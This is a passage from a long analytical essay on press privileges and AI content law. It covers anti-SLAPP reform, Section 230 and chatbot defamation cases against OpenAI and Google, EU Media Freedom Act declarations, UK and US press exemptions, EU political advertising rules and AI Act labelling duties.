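That year the legislature declared that there had been "a disturbing abuse" of the anti-SLAPP law, which had undermined the rights it was meant to protect. It added section 425.17 to the state's Code of Civil Procedure, in force from January 2004. Under the new section, a business cannot use the special motion against a suit over its sales claims if three conditions hold:

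- its main business is selling or leasing goods or services;
- the suit concerns factual statements about its own or a competitor's business or products, made to promote sales or in the course of delivering them;
- the audience is customers, or people likely to influence them (or the statement was part of a regulatory approval process).

Section 425.17 also protects suits brought purely in the public interest. The plaintiff must seek no relief beyond what the public or a class of people would receive, the case must enforce an important right and bring a significant public benefit, and the cost of suing must be out of proportion to the plaintiff's own stake. A defendant who loses the motion because of this section has no right to an immediate appeal, which removes most of the value of filing a hopeless motion.

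Newspapers also sell a product, so the legislature had to exempt the press from its own limits on the special motion. Reporters, editors and publishers covered by the state's shield law can still use the motion, as can authors of books and academic articles while they gather and process information for the public. It also remains available in suits over films, television programmes, newspaper articles and other artistic or political works, and to non-profit organisations that receive more than half their revenue from government.

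The shield law applies a status test based on an old-fashioned list of newspapers, magazines, wire services and broadcasters. The list does little harm here because the legislature described the abuse itself and did not have to rely on its description of the press. A blogger who is not on the list loses the special motion only if she mainly sells things and the suit is about her sales claims, or if the suit is a genuine public-interest case.

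The California Supreme Court has narrowly interpreted section 425.17, which limits the use of the special motion to strike. In 2010 it considered a manufacturer's lawsuit against a lawyer who had advertised for homeowners who had bought possibly defective screws. The court let the lawyer use the motion because his factual claims were about the manufacturer's product, not his own services. It also held that a plaintiff who invokes section 425.17 must prove that it applies.

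The legislature took eleven years to fix the anti-SLAPP law, which is not unusually long for legislation. It helped that every company that misused the law left a motion in a court file under its own name, and that a lawyer for an angry consumer opposed it.

### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's maker?

Anti-SLAPP laws shorten a lawsuit, while Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually defeats it outright. Section 230 was a response to two court rulings on early online services. In 1991 a federal judge in New York held that CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter on its system because it had not reviewed the content. In 1995 a New York state judge held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by moderating nothing. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and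 Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive.

Section 230 forbids treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. They don't have to show care or good intentions to benefit. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a Texas appeals court, which wrote in July 2025 that the law generally bars defamation claims against an entity that "merely passively permits" the publishing of another's content.

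Section 230's protection ends when the service is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Supporters of protecting AI companies argue that a language model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. Opponents point out that a chatbot composes new sentences. They include the law professor Eugene Volokh, who represented Crystal Cox on appeal. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, July 2026), a discussion with Volokh, covers why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

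The opponents have the better argument when a chatbot invents an accusation, because no other person provided the information. A summary that accurately repeats a false claim from someone's website is a harder case. Even if AI companies lose this dispute, Section 230 will still protect a social network where a user posts an AI-written article.

### Lawsuits over what chatbots say

OpenAI won the first notable American ruling in a defamation case over a chatbot's output. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, the chatbot falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, had defrauded the group and embezzled its money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him in May 2025 on several independent grounds.

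The judge found that the output did not state actual facts about Walters, in the circumstances in which the journalist read it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists what persuaded her: ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the document, the terms of use mentioned inaccuracies, the journalist had a copy of the real complaint, and he soon realised that the answer was fabricated. The judge also found neither negligence nor actual malice. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Goldman's blog, notes that Walters offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. He had argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it promoted ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up, but he also needed evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

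Clay Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025), observes that a newspaper that copied such a falsehood into an article would be easier to sue than OpenAI. He thinks this is good policy because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors. It does encourage warnings, but a warning attached to every answer doesn't help readers decide which answer to doubt, and it costs the company almost nothing.

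Google has relied on the same reasoning in an Illinois case about its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. According to the summaries, James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, was serving a life sentence for murder. Mealey's reports in *Google* (2026) that the company told the judge that ordinary users would not believe the summaries conveyed facts, given the disclaimers. Fox made a similar argument about Tucker Carlson, but Google is defending a product that exists to answer questions.

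According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the judge let part of Keene's suit proceed in September 2026 because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene amended his complaint in October, alleging that the falsehoods continued for more than a year after he first complained and after Google had privately apologised. He counts as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice.

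Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a similar case against Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault. His earlier suit against Meta ended in a settlement, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the Google case in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not invoke Section 230.

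Adams distinguished the Georgia ruling because it came after discovery, when the judge knew which warnings the journalist had seen. Adams had no such record and declined to assume one. She also noted that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement, so one of the reasons Walters lost would not apply.

Adams's ruling applied a low bar, since in Delaware a claim only has to be conceivable at this stage. The complaint relies partly on the chatbot's "admissions", including that it had told falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had engineered a bias against him. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly call the system a habitual liar and then rely on its word. The objection is fair, and the admissions may well be invented too, but Adams left the question for discovery.

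The harder issue is whose state of mind counts. A public figure suing an organisation must prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and nobody at Google wrote these sentences. Both plaintiffs therefore rely on having complained. Starbuck alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements came after those letters. If judges accept this argument, a person who notices a falsehood and reports it will have a much stronger claim than one who never finds out.

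German law is tougher on the companies. In January 2026 Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection. In May the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

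The Munich judges treated the overview as Google's own statement, so Google could not use the EU's liability protection for companies that host other people's content. German law does not require fault for an order of this kind, so the judges did not need to ask what anyone at Google knew. They also rejected the argument that users can check the links. They reasoned that a publisher is liable to the person it writes about for a front-page statement that makes sense on its own, even if reading further would disprove it, and that the same applies to the overview. The overview itself contained no warning that it might be unreliable.

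Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google would contest the decision. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes other rulings, in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, that reach comparable results under different branches of law. The Hamm case is open to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

### Who would sue over a missing label?

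All of these plaintiffs had an advantage because the falsehoods were about them. The Munich court allowed the publisher and its subsidiary to sue because the overviews named them. It set the AI Act aside because the parts that already applied offered only a complaint to a market surveillance authority, in addition to any remedies under other laws.

An unlabelled AI article about pension reform may name no one and contain only true statements. The harm, if any, is that thousands of readers trusted it slightly more than they would have with a label. None of them has lost a contract or a reputation, so none has much reason to sue. Deep fakes are different because the person depicted is an obvious claimant, although US courts have struck down some state laws on political deep fakes.

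Section 4 protects a publisher based on how it behaved, and this works because a claimant can force the publisher to explain in court what it checked and why it believed publication was justified. In Delaware, discovery may show what Google's staff did with Starbuck's letters. The EU's exemption for AI-written text also depends on the publisher's conduct, but a publisher that falsely claims to have reviewed an article will not usually face an opponent who is entitled to see its records.

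In some countries, competition law might allow people who haven't been defamed to sue. In Germany, for example, rivals and consumer associations can sue over unfair commercial practices, though this is of little use against a site that spreads propaganda and sells nothing. The remaining option is to complain to the authorities. The roughly 3,800 people who complained to IMY about Swedish search sites could see their own names there, but someone reading an unlabelled article has no comparable sign that anything is wrong.

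## How do platform and election laws decide who counts as the press?

Platform and election laws try to identify the press without a trial because decisions under them can't wait for one. A defamation judge can spend years finding out what a publisher checked, but a platform decides within hours whether to take down a post, and an election regulator needs to know before people vote whether an article is news or campaign spending. Four of these laws identify the press in quite different ways.

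| Law | What it spares the press | Test | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Removal or demotion of posts without notice | Status, plus a process condition on AI | The platform, starting from the publisher's self-declaration |
| UK Online Safety Act | Removal of posts without notice | Status | The platform |
| US campaign finance law | Contribution limits, spending reports and disclaimers | Status, then process | The Federal Election Commission, on request or after a complaint |
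| EU political advertising regulation | Labels, sponsor notices and limits on targeting | Process, unless somebody pays | National authorities, after publication |

### The exemption that the Digital Services Act left out

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates how online platforms moderate content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks such as election manipulation. While the European Parliament was working on the draft in 2021, newspaper and magazine publishers lobbied for a media exemption that would have stopped platforms from removing or restricting lawful press content. Parliament's legal affairs and culture committees took up versions of the idea.

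The publishers argued that press law already holds a newspaper responsible for its articles, so a private company's rules should not override its editor. They could also point to poorly explained removals. *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt* (Pitz, 2026) recounts that in 2021 Facebook and Instagram took down a post by *Monitor*, a programme on the German public broadcaster ARD, about the terrorist attack in Hanau. According to a lobbying brochure from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, the platforms cited their community standards and told *Monitor* nothing more. In 2023 Twitter, now X, briefly blocked the account of an investigative programme on ZDF, another German broadcaster, officially because of a faulty proof of age.

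Disinformation researchers opposed the exemption. EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, argued that almost any website could present itself as a press publication, and that platforms would then have to leave its propaganda online. In 2020 the group had exposed a network of more than 750 fake media outlets that promoted Indian interests. Frances Haugen, who had leaked internal Facebook documents, warned members of the Parliament in November 2021 that disinformation campaigns would exploit any special treatment for news media.

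Parliament voted the exemption down in January 2022. The final act only requires platforms to have due regard to the freedom and pluralism of the media when they enforce their terms.

The researchers were right about this proposal, because it gave very strong protection to anyone who met a loose definition and made no one responsible for checking. But the publishers also had a valid complaint. The Digital Services Act entitles every user to reasons and an appeal, and an appeal that succeeds a week later is of little use to a news programme.

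### What a publisher declares to a platform

Two years later the publishers got part of what they wanted, when the European Union adopted the Media Freedom Act with its system of declarations. Under Article 18, which has applied since August 2025, a publisher declares to a very large platform that it:

- is a media service provider, which means that it professionally supplies programmes or press publications to the public and has editorial responsibility for them;
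- tells its audience its legal name, its owners and how much it earns from state advertising;
- is editorially independent of EU governments, political parties, foreign states and any organisation that a foreign state controls or finances;
- is subject to a media regulator in at least one member state, or adheres to a widely recognised system of self-regulation, such as a press council;
- does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

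The publisher also names a contact at its regulator or press council. Platforms must publish the declarations, except for the publisher's own contact details, so that outsiders can look for false claims.

In return, a platform must give the publisher its reasons and 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis, before suspending the publisher's content, or showing it to fewer people, for breaking the platform's terms. The platform can then go ahead as planned. It must also give the publisher's complaints priority. A publisher that thinks a platform has repeatedly restricted its content without good grounds can require the platform to enter talks, and can then ask the European Board for Media Services, a body of national regulators, for an opinion.

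The notice period does not apply when the platform is acting against illegal content, protecting minors or carrying out its duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks. The exception for systemic risks is broad because it covers threats to elections and public debate. A platform could describe the same removal as enforcement of its terms, which requires 24 hours' notice, or as risk reduction, which requires none. This weakens the protection for honest publishers, but it also prevents a propaganda site with a declaration from counting on an extra day online. Platforms can probably also add a warning to a post without waiting, since a warning does not suspend or hide the post.

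The act says little about how a platform should judge a declaration. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) give more detail. They recommend a tick-box questionnaire, an electronic signature and a test to keep out bots. Publishers may upload evidence, but a platform should not reject a declaration for lack of it. The platform should consider only the declared points, not whether the publisher's content complies with the platform's terms.

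If the platform reasonably doubts that a regulator or press council covers the publisher, it must ask that body. If the body confirms it does and the publisher meets the other conditions, the platform should accept the declaration immediately. It may cancel an accepted declaration only when the publisher no longer meets a condition. A platform that rejects or cancels a declaration should give reasons, and the publisher can then turn to mediation or an out-of-court dispute body. Fact-checkers and other civil society groups can report publishers that do not meet the conditions, and the platform should then check with the regulator or press council.

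This procedure works reasonably well for the condition about oversight, since a press council has a list of its members. It works badly for the AI condition, because a press council cannot know whether a member's staff read the articles that a chatbot produced. The guidelines suggest that publishers could describe which of their staff review AI content, but this is optional, so the AI condition depends on the publisher's word. Article 18 sets no fine for a false declaration, so a publisher that lies mainly risks losing the status.

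An anonymous content farm would still find it hard to qualify, because it would have to publish its owners' names and claim a regulator or press council that the platform can check with. These requirements are therefore a better safeguard against AI content farms than the condition about AI. They are less useful against an established outlet that belongs to a press council but has quietly stopped reading what it publishes.

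Article 18 also leaves a small gap, because it promises notice to a publisher that "has submitted a declaration" without saying that the platform must have accepted it. Read literally, this protects an impostor while the platform is reviewing the declaration, although a quick rejection would solve the problem.

A declaration does not settle whether a publisher can leave the AI label off an article. In 2025 the law firm Taylor Wessing argued that a publisher making the declaration was in effect also claiming the AI Act's exemption for public-interest text. The Commission has since said that its guidelines on Article 18 do not affect Article 50 of the AI Act. The declaration also covers a whole outlet's practice, while the exemption applies text by text. But if an outlet has publicly declared that it reviews all its AI content, a regulator can hold that statement against it.

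### A year of declarations

The early complaints came mostly from publishers who could not find the form. Bergmann (2026), in *Lost and found*, an update on the EBU's campaign for the rule, reported in March that online searches rarely turned up the platforms' declaration pages and that some publishers only found them through a direct link. The platforms had also designed the process very differently:

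- Meta let an organisation declare all its Facebook and Instagram accounts at once by ticking boxes.
- YouTube required a separate declaration for each account.
- TikTok asked publishers to fill in a Word document and email it.
- X used a Google form, which required a Google account.
- LinkedIn simply asked for an email.

Snapchat and the Apple and Google app stores had nothing at that point. The European Commission has since told Pitz that it believes the rule covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

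Bergmann praised Meta's form and called TikTok's questions overly detailed, a fair complaint from a public broadcaster with dozens of accounts and a press office. But an impostor can fill in a two-minute form as quickly as an honest publisher can, and TikTok's extra questions may be the only ones an impostor would struggle to answer.

It is unclear whether the notice rule works. In September 2026 Bergmann told Pitz that platforms were still removing content, or quietly showing it to fewer people, often without the required notice, and that TikTok was a particular problem. The European Federation of Journalists also believed platforms were breaking the rule. But none of the media organisations Pitz asked, including ZDF and the German newspaper publishers' association, could name a case in which a platform had deleted content from a registered outlet. TikTok denied the accusation. The lack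 of examples doesn't settle the matter, since limits on a post's reach may be hard for a publisher to prove, but after a year one would expect at least one documented deletion.

Platforms must report each year how often they restricted declared publishers' content, how many declarations they rejected or cancelled, and why. They published the first reports in 2026, and Pitz found that the figures gave an incomplete picture. The counts of rejected and cancelled declarations deserve more attention because they are the best available sign of how many unqualified outlets try to obtain the status.

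Many of the arguments against the media exemption in the Digital Services Act came up again over Article 18. Wikimedia, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups objected that manipulative actors could gain the privileged status and distort public debate. They also thought journalism had bigger problems, such as biased algorithms and the concentration of online advertising in a few companies. German newspaper publishers wanted platforms to block journalism only if it was illegal. Later, European media associations asked unsuccessfully for regulators or press councils to have the final say over removals.

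Papaevangelou and van Drunen (2026) argue in *Institutionalising platform dependence* that the act gives platforms so many of the procedural tasks that it may entrench their power over journalism, and they call for measures that change the structure of the market. This is a serious objection, since a platform may dislike an outlet's reporting and still decide whether that outlet counts as media. But if platforms had to accept every declaration, nobody would stop impostors. Giving the decision to regulators would help with both problems where regulators are independent, but would be dangerous where the government controls them. At present regulators have a supporting role. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, expects platforms to consult national authorities when an outlet's status is uncertain, and notes that platforms' practices already differ.

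### Britain's recognised news publishers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives similar protection to any "recognised news publisher". The BBC, the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C and licensed broadcasters that publish news qualify automatically. Any other organisation qualifies only if its main purpose is to publish news-related material, which includes opinion and celebrity gossip. The material must come from different people and be subject to editorial control. The organisation must publish in the course of a business, though not necessarily for profit, and must take legal responsibility for what it publishes in the UK. It also needs a standards code, a complaints procedure and a UK business address, and it must say publicly who controls it.

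Before a large platform removes a recognised publisher's content or acts against its account, the platform must warn the publisher and give it a reasonable time to respond, unless the platform could be liable for leaving the content up. The act also exempts news publishers' content from the general safety duties that platforms have for other users' posts. This makes the British status somewhat more valuable than the European one.

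It is also easier to get. Publishers can write their own standards code, and two contributors are enough to satisfy the words "different persons". The act creates no register of recognised publishers, so each platform has to decide who qualifies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises the platforms but does not certify publishers. Hacked Off, which campaigns for tougher press regulation, said the conditions were so loose that extremist and disinformation sites could meet them.

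Parliament had a good reason to accept a publisher's own code. After the phone-hacking scandal, most large British newspapers refused to join a regulator with official recognition, and the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* joined no outside regulator, choosing to police themselves under their own codes. A condition strict enough to exclude a fringe site that wrote its own code would also have excluded these two papers, or forced them to join a body they had rejected on principle.

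The Online Safety Act's treatment of state-linked outlets is harder to defend. The act excludes banned terrorist organisations and entities under UK sanctions, which keeps out the Russian broadcaster RT, whose parent company the UK sanctioned in 2022. But unlike the European declaration, it does not require a publisher to be independent of governments. In 2021 Ofcom revoked the television licence of CGTN, a Chinese state channel, after finding that the company holding the licence did not control the programmes. The act requires no comparable inquiry before a publisher gains its status. A state outlet that is not under sanctions could probably qualify with a London office, its own code and a complaints page.

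The British rule is largely untested. The duty to warn publishers applies only to the largest services, known as Category 1, which Ofcom must first put on a register. Ofcom planned to publish the register in summer 2025 but postponed it when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the criteria in court.

### The American press exemption

The US Federal Election Campaign Act limits what people can give to candidates and requires public reports of spending to influence federal elections. Without a press exemption, a newspaper's endorsement might count as campaign spending, and an interview arranged with a candidate might count as an illegal corporate donation. Since 1974 the law has exempted any news story, commentary or editorial distributed by a broadcaster, newspaper, magazine or other periodical. The exemption is narrower for outlets that a party, political committee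 or candidate owns or controls. In 2006 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the law, extended the exemption to online publications.

The FEC decides whether the press exemption applies by asking whether the speaker is a press entity, and then whether it was acting as one in the activity at issue. The test goes back to a 1981 case about *Reader's Digest*. The magazine had published an article on the car accident at Chappaquiddick, in which a passenger of Senator Edward Kennedy died, and had sent television stations a video reconstruction. The FEC began investigating whether the video was illegal corporate spending against Kennedy, who was running for president. A federal judge in New York held that the FEC could examine matters such as the magazine's sources, research and motives only after determining that the exemption did not apply.

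This order keeps officials out of editors' decisions unless the exemption fails, but it also means the FEC has to decide whether the exemption applies without examining those decisions, mainly by looking at what the publisher normally does.

In *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986), a publisher failed the second part of the test. The anti-abortion group had a regular newsletter, but before the 1978 primary elections it printed more than 100,000 copies of a "Special Edition" that told readers how to "vote pro-life" and featured photographs of the candidates it favoured. The Supreme Court refused to treat the Special Edition as an issue of the newsletter because the usual staff had not produced it, it had no masthead or issue number, and it went to about twenty times as many people, most of whom had never received the newsletter.

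The group won even without the exemption, because the Court held that the ban on corporate campaign spending was unconstitutional when applied to a small ideological organisation of this kind. A constitutional guarantee sometimes protects people whom a law's exemption leaves out.

In 2004 the FEC refused the press exemption to Citizens United, a conservative group that makes political documentaries, because the group had made very few films since its founding sixteen years earlier. By 2010 its politics had not changed, but film-making had become its regular business. It had made more than a dozen films and spent a substantial part of its budget on them. The FEC concluded in an advisory opinion that June that the films and the advertisements for them were exempt.

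The FEC refused the exemption to the publisher of the *National Enquirer*, which had a much longer record. In 2016 the publisher paid Karen McDougal $150,000 for her account of an affair with Donald Trump, to keep it out of the news before the election. The FEC did not accept that buying a story to bury it for a candidate was a press function. The publisher's successor agreed to pay a $187,500 penalty in 2021.

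The test thus depends on whether a publisher has departed from its usual practice. It can catch a campaign group that prints one flyer, but not an operation that publishes political articles every day from its first day, which an AI-run site can do at very little cost.

In another 2010 decision, *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend as much as they like on election messages, provided they do so independently of candidates. Before that, a company that lost the press exemption might have had to stay silent. Now it can publish the same material but has to report the spending and say who paid. For independent speakers, the press exemption is now largely an exemption from disclosure, much like the one for AI-written text. It still does more for outlets that work with a campaign, because coordinated spending counts as a contribution.

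### Party money behind local news

Hundreds of American websites look like local newspapers but exist mainly to promote a party or cause. Critics call them "pink slime", after a cheap meat filler. In June 2024 NewsGuard, which also tracks AI content farms, counted 1,265 of these sites, including a Russian network. That was slightly more than the 1,213 daily newspapers then left in the country. The count is more than two years old and comes from an election year, so it may not reflect the number today.

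The largest domestic group has been Metric Media, a conservative network connected to the businessman Brian Timpone. In October 2020 the *New York Times* counted nearly 1,300 sites in Timpone's network and reported that political operatives, think tanks and public relations firms could order articles from it. One freelance reporter received $22 for a *Maine Business Daily* piece that portrayed Sara Gideon, Maine's Democratic Senate candidate, as a hypocrite. A federal campaign that buys coverage has to report the payment like any other expense, but readers would have to search its filings to find out.

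Democrats have a smaller and better-staffed version. ACRONYM, a non-profit that worked to elect Democrats, launched Courier Newsroom in 2019. Its sites include *The Copper Courier* in Arizona and *Cardinal & Pine* in North Carolina. They employ reporters, and Courier paid Facebook to show their articles to voters in swing states. In 2020 the conservative group Americans for Public Trust complained to the FEC that Courier was a political committee and so had to register and disclose its donors. The FEC dismissed the complaint in 2022, accepting that Courier was a press entity and was acting as one.

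Earlier decisions pointed the same way. The FEC approved the exemption for Fired Up, a group of progressive blogs, in 2005, and rejected a complaint against the Democratic blog *Daily Kos* in 2007. The FEC does not require an outlet to be objective or consider whether it checks its facts. An outlet loses the exemption if a party, candidate or political committee owns it, but a non-profit with the same donors and aims may not count as any of these.

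The FEC's decision on Courier seems right under this law. American newspapers were openly partisan for much of their history, and few people would want a commission of party appointees to rule on which papers are real. But a name like *The Copper Courier* suggests a local paper, and the exemption removes the one official record where a suspicious reader could see who paid for it. Courier has reporters and names itself as the owner, but someone using the same exemption for a thousand automated sites would be harder to find.

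Enforcement has recently been weak. The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to decide a complaint or issue an advisory opinion. It lost its quorum at the start of May 2025 and could do neither for the rest of the year.

### When payment turns an article into an advertisement

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors, and messages that are both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or legislation. Such an advertisement must carry a label identifying it as political and naming the sponsor, and must link to a notice with details such as the amount paid. The regulation also limits targeting based on personal data and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote.

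These rules don't cover political opinions and other editorial content published under someone's editorial responsibility, in any medium, unless somebody provides "specific remuneration" for preparing, placing, promoting or publishing them. An opinion article that a party sends to a newspaper is therefore an advertisement if the party pays for the space, but not if the editor prints the same text, with the same edits, for free.

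Payment is a good dividing line because it is a question of fact, and nobody has to judge whether an article is fair or its author is a real journalist. A partisan magazine can therefore attack the government every week without becoming an advertiser. The line also fits the law's purpose of telling voters who is paying to persuade them.

Its weak point is the word "specific", because a donor who pays for one article has bought an advertisement, while a donor who covers the annual budget of an outlet that reliably publishes such articles probably has not. Courier began more or less this way. The European Media Freedom Act narrows this gap by requiring media outlets to make their owners' names easily available, but donors are not necessarily owners.

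Payments are also easy to hide. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the constitutional court annulled, influencers took money for election videos without marking them as advertising. Viewers could not tell these videos from personal opinions, which the regulation does not cover. A hidden payment for an article in a friendly outlet would raise the same difficulty.

Sponsors must tell the companies that sell them advertising whether a message is political, and those companies must make sure that the required information is complete. This is self-declaration again, although the companies can be fined for missing details. A publisher that regards an article as editorial content declares nothing. National authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines of up to 6% of annual turnover, but someone first has to suspect that the publisher was paid.

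The rule's biggest effect so far has been on platforms that sell advertising. Google and Meta judged the obligations too burdensome and stopped selling political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025. In November 2026 Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, invited interested parties to Brussels to review early experience, clarify the law and make compliance easier (European Commission, *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*, 2026).

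The withdrawal gives campaigns more reason to use editorial content. A party that can't buy advertisements on Facebook or YouTube can still use a chatbot to write an article and offer it to a sympathetic outlet. If an editor reviews the article, takes responsibility for it and publishes it without payment, it needs neither a political advertising label nor an AI label. If the party pays, the article must carry the political label, but the outlet could still omit that AI wrote it, because the AI Act's exemption doesn't depend on payment.

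## What must be labelled under the EU AI Act, and what falls outside?

Article 50 of the AI Act contains four separate duties, each with its own exceptions, so an editor who checks an AI-written article can publish it without a label but has to label an AI-made video of a politician.

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of chatbots and other systems that interact with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | The AI's nature is obvious |
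| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing, or changes that don't substantially alter the input |
| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to them | Only the one for crime (below) |
| 50(4) | Deployers that make deep fakes or publish public-interest text | Label the content | Reviewed text that somebody answers for; a lighter label for evident art and satire |

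Each duty also has an exception for some lawful uses in detecting or investigating crime.

The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The European Commission (2026) also said in July that they would become applicable only after formal adoption in every official language. In early November its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered them in all 24 languages except Romanian. National regulators will probably still start from the guidelines, because they have nothing else as detailed.

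### What the provider must build in

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark whatever their systems generate in a form that software can read, and to give people who come across the content a way to detect the mark. A watermark that only the provider can check does not satisfy the law. The European Commission lets providers choose among techniques such as watermarks, signed metadata and logs of past output, but the combination must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

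Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, read the same paragraph as also requiring a notice that humans can understand. They wrote before the final guidelines, in which the Commission treats a visible notice from the provider as optional. Their technical doubts remain more relevant than this reading. They point out that even ordinary compression, resizing or cropping can damage a watermark, and that one company's detector may not recognise another's mark.

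The European Commission excludes source code, single words and image captions from the marking requirement. Under the exceptions for standard editing and minor changes, it also excludes spelling corrections, transcripts and translations. Summaries must be marked, and so must paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

The Commission lists a human-checked AI translation of an article as an example of text that the editorial exemption covers. This implies that an unchecked translation on a matter of public interest needs a label. But the translation system's provider doesn't have to mark its output, so a regulator looking for missing labels would have no hidden signal to detect.

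A mark shows that AI made something but does not identify who used the AI. The Commission says providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. This sensibly protects anonymous writers, although it means the mark cannot help trace a propaganda site to its owner.

The duty to mark output applies to AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, not to the underlying models. The Commission only encourages companies that release models to build marking into them. Free and open-source systems are not exempt, so someone who downloads a model and builds an article generator on it probably becomes that system's provider and has to mark its output. A publisher that did this and wanted to hide that AI wrote its articles would then be responsible for marking them.

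The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. During those four months, a publisher could legally get unmarked text by choosing an older chatbot. Providers of old and new systems now have the same duty.

### When is something a deep fake?

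The deployer's first labelling duty concerns deep fakes. The European Commission divides the legal definition of a deep fake into four elements, all of which must be present.

1. **Resemblance.** The image, audio or video must be highly similar to its subject, but need not be identical.
2. **An existing subject.** The subject must exist, or be something that plausibly could exist or could have existed.
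3. **A person, object, place, entity or event.** "Entities" here means animals and other living things. An invented but realistic human being counts as a person.
4. **A false appearance of being authentic or truthful.** The content must be capable of misleading someone about how it came about or about the facts it shows.

The second element goes further than the text of the Act, which covers only "existing" persons, objects and so on. The Commission reasons that a realistic invention can deceive people as well as a copy can, so a photorealistic picture of a flood in a village that doesn't exist can be a deep fake. This is a good result, because a fabricated event can mislead readers without showing any real person. But it reads "existing" very broadly, and the Court of Justice may not accept it.

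The fourth element does not depend on the deployer's intentions. Even if a company means no harm, its content is still a deep fake if the audience would take it for real. The deployer must consider everyone who is likely to see the content, including children and people who know little about AI, and misleading one of these groups can be enough. It does not have to consider people outside its reasonably foreseeable audience who see the content only because a stranger shared it.

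Context can also exclude realistic content from the definition of a deep fake. Film audiences do not expect a background to be real, so a scene with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deep fake. Fully AI-generated actors and digital copies of dead actors are likely to be deep fakes.

The Commission's other examples include:

- **Deep fakes:** a podcast that clones the voices of a newspaper's regular presenters; a speech by someone who looks like a politician; a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff; a product image that makes the goods look better than they are.
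- **Not deep fakes:** a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower; mice debating cheese in an advertisement; a cartoon made from a picture of a historical event; a real television presenter walking through mountains while an AI-altered animation behind him shows how the glaciers have retreated.

The glacier example helps science and news programmes because it leaves them free to use AI for obvious illustration. Documentary makers should be more careful, because the Commission thinks that AI-made scenes which misrepresent people or events in a documentary are likely to be deep fakes.

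Photographs are harder to classify because almost every phone now alters them. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) discusses Google's "Best Take" feature, which swaps faces between shots so that everyone in a group photo smiles with open eyes. The Commission says in its final guidelines that colour correction, noise reduction and removing a passer-by may be too minor to create a deep fake. But it lists face replacement among the changes that providers must mark, and warns that heavily editing the background of news pictures can affect whether people see them as authentic. Swapping in a smile seems harmless in a wedding photo, but doing so in a newspaper picture of ministers leaving failed talks would change what readers learn from it.

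### A newsroom's deep fake still needs a label

The editorial exemption covers only text. Suppose a newspaper uses a chatbot to draft a script about the town budget, and an editor checks it. The newspaper can print the script without a label. If it then uses a clone of its presenter's voice to read the script in a podcast, it must label the podcast, even though an editor approved the script.

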